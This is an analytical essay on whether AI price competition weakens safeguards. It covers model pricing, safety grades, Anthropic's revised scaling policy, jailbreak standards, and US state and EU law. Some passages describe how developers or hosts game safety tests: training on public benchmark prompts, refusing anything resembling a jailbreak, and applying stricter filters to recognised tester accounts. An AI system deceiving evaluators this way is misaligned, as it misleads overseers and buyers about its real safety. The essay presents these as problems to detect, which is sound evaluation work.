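Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is the clearest counterexample to the claim that price cuts weaken safeguards. It was about 40% cheaper to use than its predecessor when repeated input is counted, and came with additional safeguards, according to Delo.ua's *Anthropic та OpenAI знизили ціни на моделі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian report based on the Financial Times.

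Anthropic listed Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 and gave it the same cyber safeguards, except that it relaxed the rules on vulnerabilities in source code. Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model* reported that Anthropic also exempted Opus 5 from the 30-day retention rule, so the cheaper model got less monitoring. But Anthropic's tests had found Opus 5 much worse than its most capable model at exploiting vulnerabilities, and business customers disliked the retention rule, so price is not the most likely reason for these differences.

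The price of GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, fell much further. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits the cut to efficiency and adds that GPT-5.6 helped make itself cheaper to run. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and Woolf points out that at its old price Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both explanations can be true, but they have different consequences for safeguards. A seller whose serving costs fall as fast as its prices keeps its profit margin, but one that cuts prices without cutting those costs has to accept a smaller margin or spend less on something else, which could include safeguards.

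Price cuts put some pressure on even an efficient seller, because a cheaper model doesn't make its filter cheaper. Luna's output cost $6 per million tokens in June and $1.20 after the July cut, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, launched in September at $0.50. A filter that costs $0.20 per million tokens, the retail price of Llama Guard 4, would have gone from 3% of the output price to 17% and then to 40%. OpenAI runs its own filters and probably pays much less. Nobody has published a test of Luna's safeguards from before and after the cut, so there's no way to tell whether they changed.

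Lower prices also don't have to reduce a developer's revenue. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models. Its customers paid 43% as much per token on average in the autumn as in April, but their total spending had risen. A developer with growing revenue can cut its prices and still increase its safety budget.

The best evidence over time for a link between price and safety comes from DeepSeek, which raised its prices. V4.1 Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak hours, up from $0.28 for V4 Flash in April. Fangcun AI found the newer model safer than earlier V4 models in several tests of agents. DeepSeek also raised V4 Pro's price in August and paid for an outside safety assessment of a version labeled 0813, apparently from the same week. This is consistent with higher revenue funding safety work. But new models are often safer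 than old ones regardless of price, and DeepSeek was by then facing official attention in both China and the United States.

### Safety grades and publications

Companies that compete on price publish less about safety. SemiAnalysis found safety results for fewer than 4% of Chinese model releases. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, for example, it advertised the model's coding scores but reported no results for safeguards, agent hijacking or cyber capabilities, according to CAISI.

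The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades the major developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The area closest to safeguards, "current harms", covers safety benchmark scores and protection against attacks, but also privacy, watermarks and military use.

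| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | C- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | D | F | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No full one |

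(A safety framework is a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.)

The three Chinese companies are all in the bottom five overall, and two of them got worse in the first half of 2026. These grades give the claim only limited support, because much of the companies' low standing comes from missing documents, such as frameworks and whistleblowing policies, and a company can have good safeguards without publishing either. In the current-harms column, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI, two American companies with far more money.

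The grades are also a poor measure of change. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators between editions, so a drop from D to D- may not reflect any change at the company. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the July grades can't reflect the American price cuts. Its reviewers rely mainly on public information, so they can't easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. The institute also sent companies a survey with questions about safety teams, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't return it. Staff numbers, which would be a better guide to spending, are therefore missing for several of the companies where they matter most.

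DeepSeek doesn't seem to have lost many customers because of its bad grades. In the week of October 5 to 11, it received 24.5% of all requests on OpenRouter, more than any other model developer, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Chinese models together took about 48%, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can easily switch models, and they may care more about price than a bank would. Still, a model developer in this market could reasonably conclude that a failing grade does no commercial harm.

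### The race for capability

Price competition and the race for capability should affect AI companies' safeguards differently. Price competition reduces the money a seller earns on each request, which gives it a reason to cut safeguards that add a cost to every request, such as filters and abuse monitoring. In the race for capability, a delayed release can leave a company behind its rivals, so it has a reason to cut anything that could hold up a release, including long tests and promises to stop development.

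The best-documented retreat from a safety commitment was a response to competition over capability. Anthropic had committed to pause development or release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that pledge. The stated reason is that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. An executive quoted by Semafor said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This reasoning concerns rivals' progress, not their prices. The timing also fits, since Anthropic changed the policy months before its summer price cuts.

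The new policy ties some of Anthropic's promises to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in building a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
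| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The last row is one of the few places where a developer's policy makes a safeguard depend on its cost. Anthropic has promised to try to copy methods that cost little, which gives cheap safeguards an advantage. In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but that this might not remain true of stricter levels. This warning is the nearest any leading developer has come to saying that money limits its safeguards. It concerns future protections, such as security against the most capable governments, and not the filters that customers meet today.

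Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any protection already in place. They also thought its old pledge to pause was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had long allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous, since doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. But they worried that dropping the pledge would make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and give other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

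### Customers who dislike refusals

Competition can also loosen safeguards without any change in price, because customers leave when a model refuses their legitimate work. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to one of Z.ai's models after an American one refused its security work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with cautious filters that passed many sensitive questions to a less capable model, and developers complained. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same basic price per token and promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

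This could be a real improvement. Suppose a filter intervenes 1,000 times, and only 50 of those requests are harmful. If the developer makes the filter more accurate and removes 850 false alarms, the filter still catches all 50, and customers see 85% fewer interruptions. If the developer gets the same reduction only by making the filter less sensitive, the filter will miss some of the 50. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between the two.

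### Other reasons for weak safeguards

Low-cost developers differ from the leading American ones in many ways besides price, and some of these differences explain their weak safeguards at least as well as price does.

Youth is the least convincing explanation for weak safeguards, although all three companies with failing grades (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) were founded in 2023. Anthropic was less than three years old when it published its first safety policy, and Z.ai, founded in 2019, is older than Anthropic and still has no framework.

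Low revenue is a more plausible explanation, because a serious red-teaming program could take a noticeable share of what Z.ai earns. However, xAI has had far more money, and it got an F on current harms, the area closest to safeguards, where Z.ai got a C-. xAI did slightly better than Z.ai on risk assessment and safety frameworks. Revenue also depends partly on price competition, since a company that charges a tenth as much needs ten times the sales to earn the same amount. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If money was the obstacle, its safeguards and safety publications should improve steadily from here.

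Open release explains the missing filters better than low prices do. A developer that gives away its weights can't make other people run a filter, so it has less reason to build a good one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 helps separate the two explanations because it is open-weight but not especially cheap. Outlook Business lists K3's output price at $15 per million tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In government tests, K3's safeguards still didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But open release doesn't excuse weak refusal training, since GLM-5.2 is also open-weight and resists public jailbreaks.

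The law probably matters too. Chinese rules give developers strong reasons to control political content but much weaker reasons to prevent jailbreaks that produce malware. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Chinese companies for leaving the most serious risks to the government, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity". Government pressure can work quickly, however. Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' hacking skills after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed its export ban. In Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the whole industry's poor grades on a lack of regulation. But Mistral came last despite operating under the European Union's AI rules, which suggests that law alone may not be enough.

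A shortage of computing power could discourage DeepSeek from filtering every request, but it is a weaker explanation for poor refusal training. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek's peak-hour prices suggest that it runs short of computing power at busy times. Refusal training, however, needs very little computing power, as the repair of the models distilled from R1 showed.

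Open release and domestic rules are the explanations that best fit the evidence, because they account for both the missing filters and the sudden changes of late 2026. Price competition may add to the problem by keeping revenue low, but no developer's record shows that effect separately from the others.

### Hospitals and vehicle inspections

Economists have measured how competition affects hidden quality in older industries, where they had better data. English hospitals are a good example because rule changes led them to compete for contracts partly on price in the 1990s. Buyers could see waiting times, but each hospital's death rates weren't public until 1999. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition shortened their waiting times but had higher death rates after heart attacks. They appear to have reduced waits at the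 expense of quality that buyers couldn't see.

From 2006, the government encouraged patients to choose between hospitals but fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could compete only on quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that competition now saved lives. Where a hospital's market was 10% less concentrated, its death rate after heart attacks fell by about 3%. This is some of the best evidence that price competition can damage hidden quality in a way that other competition doesn't. But patients also had more information about quality by then, so fixed prices may not fully explain the difference.

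Unlike heart care, AI safeguards often protect someone other than the customer. Vehicle emissions tests are a closer comparison, because drivers want their cars to pass and everyone else breathes the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more local competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state restricted what stations could charge, so there was little price competition and it can't have been the main cause. The stations competed by being lenient. An AI host could similarly attract customers by refusing fewer requests, and a rule that kept AI prices high wouldn't stop that.

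## How could safeguard quality be made visible or compulsory?

Public tests can show buyers which models have weak safeguards, but buyers have little reason to act on results that mainly concern harm to other people. Legal duties can address that harm, but new laws in three American states place their main duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out Z.ai. The laws also don't cover companies that only host other developers' models.

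| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public grades | Buyers can't compare safeguards | Developers can train for the test |
| A minimum standard in purchasing contracts | Buyers don't know how much safety to ask for | It affects only sellers who want those contracts |
| Liability | Outsiders bear the harm | Victims must trace the harm to a provider |
| Mandatory audits | Outsiders can't check a company's claims | The company may write the rules that the auditor checks |
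| Duties on hosts | Hosts save money by dropping filters and monitoring | Foreign hosts and private servers are hard to reach |

### Public grades and how to game them

MLCommons already grades AI systems. According to Maple and colleagues, its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 test prompts in each supported language. MLCommons divides these into a public practice set and a private official set, so developers can use the practice set to find weaknesses but can't train a model on the exact questions that determine its grade.

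Testing with both public and private prompts also helps expose cheating. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of 1,000 public prompts and 15% of 1,000 private prompts of the same kind. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the developer probably trained the model on the public prompts or close copies of them.

MLCommons keeps all the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark secret. Publishing them would make it easier to train for the test and give attackers a ready-made collection. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test, which MLCommons tries to make up for by keeping the evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers to review.

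When a tester sends secret questions through a company's own service, however, the questions end up in that company's logs, so the tester has to keep replacing them. Testers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them privately.

A developer can also game a test without seeing the questions, by training its model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Testers could also put harmless questions inside the same jailbreaks and count how many the model refuses.

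A host can also recognize the tester's account and apply stricter filters to it. Testers can counter this by buying access through ordinary accounts at unannounced times.

Even an accurate grade can mislead buyers if it covers the model but not the host's service. A grade for an open-weight model measures its refusal training, and a host could advertise that grade while running no filter and not monitoring users for abuse. A grade useful for comparing hosts would have to apply to one host's service on a given date. It still wouldn't cover abuse monitoring, which takes much longer to test.

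### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, published in July 2026, sets a pass mark, whereas grades leave buyers to decide how much safety is enough. To pass, a model must have safeguards that stop every known or easily found jailbreak of the types covered from reliably getting practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

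Version 1.0 covers combinations of 67 techniques, most of which FAR.AI adapted from public sources. It leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which cost more to run but can work better against the strongest safeguards. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defenses that several developers already use, so a company can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test. FAR.AI hasn't applied the standard to any low-cost developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro would almost certainly fail, because each of the three jailbreaks that Struppek and colleagues tried on it worked more than 99% of the time.

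Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert. If none of 1,000 random attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%:

3 / 1,000 = 0.003

Across 100 million combinations, that would allow up to 300,000 working jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore warns that a pass does not guarantee safety.

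The standard is also awkward to apply to open-weight models, because their developers can't make anyone else run the filters and monitors that Timm and colleagues recommend. FAR.AI would have to test either the weights alone, which would be a harder test to pass, or each host's service separately.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI. This is a good idea because governments have to deal with attacks on their citizens, so they have more reason than most buyers to pay for safeguards against misuse. But a host could sell a filtered service to the government and an unfiltered one to everyone else, unless the contract covered all the host's services.

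### Government tests in the United States and China

Government testers can get access that other testers can't, such as access to closed models with their filters off. But they don't test every major model for the same things. NIST's page on Kimi K3, for example, compares the model's hacking ability with GLM-5.2's, but a buyer also needs to know how often jailbreaks succeed.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed American agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for assessing their cyber capabilities. Classified results may help the government decide which models need attention, but they can't help customers choose a provider.

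China has its own testing program, run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. In July 2025 it published safety and security ratings of 15 models (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

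These are the low-cost developers that FAR.AI's standard has missed so far. CAICT gave 11 of 15 domestic models a medium or high rating, which suggests that it isn't simply promoting Chinese companies. However, it anonymized most of the results it reported, so customers can't use those results to decide which models to avoid. For instance, it found that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, but it didn't name the model.

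For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicize results. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register. In theory, buyers could treat a missing certificate as a bad sign, which would push all but the worst companies to register. But DeepSeek led OpenRouter's traffic months after getting a failing safety grade, so the pressure from buyers may be weak.

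### Liability

If providers had to compensate the victims of misuse, they would have a reason to prevent it even when customers didn't care. In the earlier example, safeguards cost a host $0.30 per million tokens. They are worth $0.10 to buyers and save outsiders $1.00. If the host expects to pay for a share *x* of the harm to outsiders, safeguards are profitable when

$0.10 + *x* × $1.00 > $0.30

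or when *x* is above 20%.

The real share could easily be lower. A phishing victim seldom knows which model wrote the email, let alone which host ran it. A small host may also be unable to pay. If it has $2 million in assets and causes $50 million in harm, its victims can recover at most 4%. Requiring hosts to keep records and carry insurance would help with both problems, although the records would raise the privacy objections that Anthropic faced when it began keeping prompts.

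The recent state laws do little to strengthen liability. The New York and Illinois laws give victims no new right to sue, though they leave existing rights in place. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

### Whom the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53 dates from September 2025. New York's governor signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its starting date as January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the other two laws but adds mandatory independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

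The laws define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a "large frontier developer" as a company that trained one and had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California uses the same figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the final law, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The developer must give the auditor access to the necessary documents and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

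These audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, but they don't set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's disclosure requirements and followed a framework that the company wrote. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The bill bans fees that depend on the result and financial ties between the two, but an auditor may still want to be hired again. The vehicle inspection stations in New York that were lenient with their customers had a similar incentive.

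The penalties are small as well. Illinois and New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% and 0.6%.

The laws also cover only very large disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most phishing and fraud causes far less harm than that.

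### Three low-cost cases

Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the threshold, so it needs no framework or audit. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, it will first pass the threshold in 2028, at $840 million. Z.ai would then become a large frontier developer in January 2029, provided that it had trained a frontier model, and Illinois would require its first audit process to begin about 90 days later.

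The revenue threshold also favors low prices directly. A company that charges $25 per million tokens reaches $500 million after selling 20 trillion tokens. A company that charges DeepSeek's discounted price of $0.87 could sell about 575 trillion before the main duties applied, so it could handle almost 29 times as much traffic, including any abuse, without an audit.

A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in the Illinois bill and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply only to large frontier developers, so these lighter duties may have little force.

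Many cheap models probably don't reach the computing threshold either. A common estimate of the computing used in training is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, or 3% of the state laws' threshold. R1 started from the same base model, so the laws would not have covered it unless its later training had used around 30 times as much computing as the original run.

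New York's original law also covered models made by distillation, according to National Law Review, if their computing costs exceeded $5 million, the figure given in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended version dropped this provision. This change probably matters less for low-cost providers than for the budget tiers of large companies, because the original law applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

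A company that only hosts other developers' models isn't a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The host's revenue doesn't change this. Both states' texts penalize "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a filed disclosure, but only large frontier developers have to file one, so the clause probably doesn't apply to hosts.

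Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model using 1.2 × 10^26 calculations, and another firm downloads it and uses 10^22 more to fine-tune it. New York's law counts the original training and the later changes together, so the adapted version is still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. The second firm used one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the law doesn't appear to cover it, even if its changes weakened the model's refusals.

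### The European Union's broader rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, regardless of revenue, to document their models, inform companies that build on those models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses what the law calls a systemic risk.

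The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing one. The developer then has to test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

| Company | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
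|---|---|---|
| Developer with Z.ai's 2025 revenue | No framework or audit; lighter duties above 10^26 calculations | Basic duties; risk testing above 10^25 calculations |
| Host of another company's unmodified model | Not covered as a developer | Usually not covered as a model provider |
| Firm that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model | Apparently not covered | Usually not treated as a new model's provider |
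| Large American developer with a model above 10^26 | Framework and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Full duties |

The EU's approach covers low-cost developers better, which matters because a small company can release a dangerous model. But it still leaves a gap for hosts and fine-tuners. Under Commission guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained with only about a third of the computing at which the law presumes systemic risk.

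### Extending duties to hosts

Some counter-terrorism specialists want legal duties to follow a model along its supply chain, from the developer to the sites that distribute its weights and the companies that run it for customers. Under their proposal, hosts would have to make reasonable checks on customers who run models without refusals at large scale. Before publishing weights, developers would have to try to remove their own safeguards and report the results. If the safeguards came off easily and the model was highly capable, the developer might have to restrict or cancel its release.

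Putting duties on hosts makes sense because they control the filters and hold the customer accounts, payment details and any logs. The proposal doesn't specify how strict the customer checks should be, so its cost is hard to estimate.

Small hosts could reasonably object to the cost of audits. A hypothetical $200,000 annual audit would take 10% of the revenue of a host that earns $2 million, but only 0.04% for a company that earns $500 million. Exempting small hosts would solve this but give abusers an obvious place to go. It would be better to require every host of a highly capable model to run a basic filter, and to require audits only above a certain volume of traffic. The computing cost of a filter rises and falls with sales, so it would burden small hosts less than a fixed audit fee. Measuring traffic in tokens rather than revenue would prevent hosts with low prices from serving more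 traffic before they need an audit. Even a basic filter could cost a large share of the price of the cheapest models, so the filter requirement should depend on a model's capabilities.

Safeguard rules are harder to enforce abroad. The RAISE Act applies to models that operate even partly in New York, so it can legally cover a Chinese developer, but a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. A host in a permissive country could similarly serve foreign customers with little risk of enforcement. Regulators have more power over hosts with local servers or large business customers, since those customers could refuse to buy from a supplier that breaks the law.

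A duty on hosts cannot cover someone who runs a model on a private server. Regulators could also place duties on the cloud companies that rent out hardware for the largest models. But checking what customers run on rented machines would mean inspecting private computing, and businesses often choose open-weight models to keep their data private.

Rules for developers work best before release for the same reason. A regulator could require DeepSeek to test its next model against the jailbreaks that worked on V4 Pro, but it couldn't recall the copies of V4 Pro that people have already downloaded.
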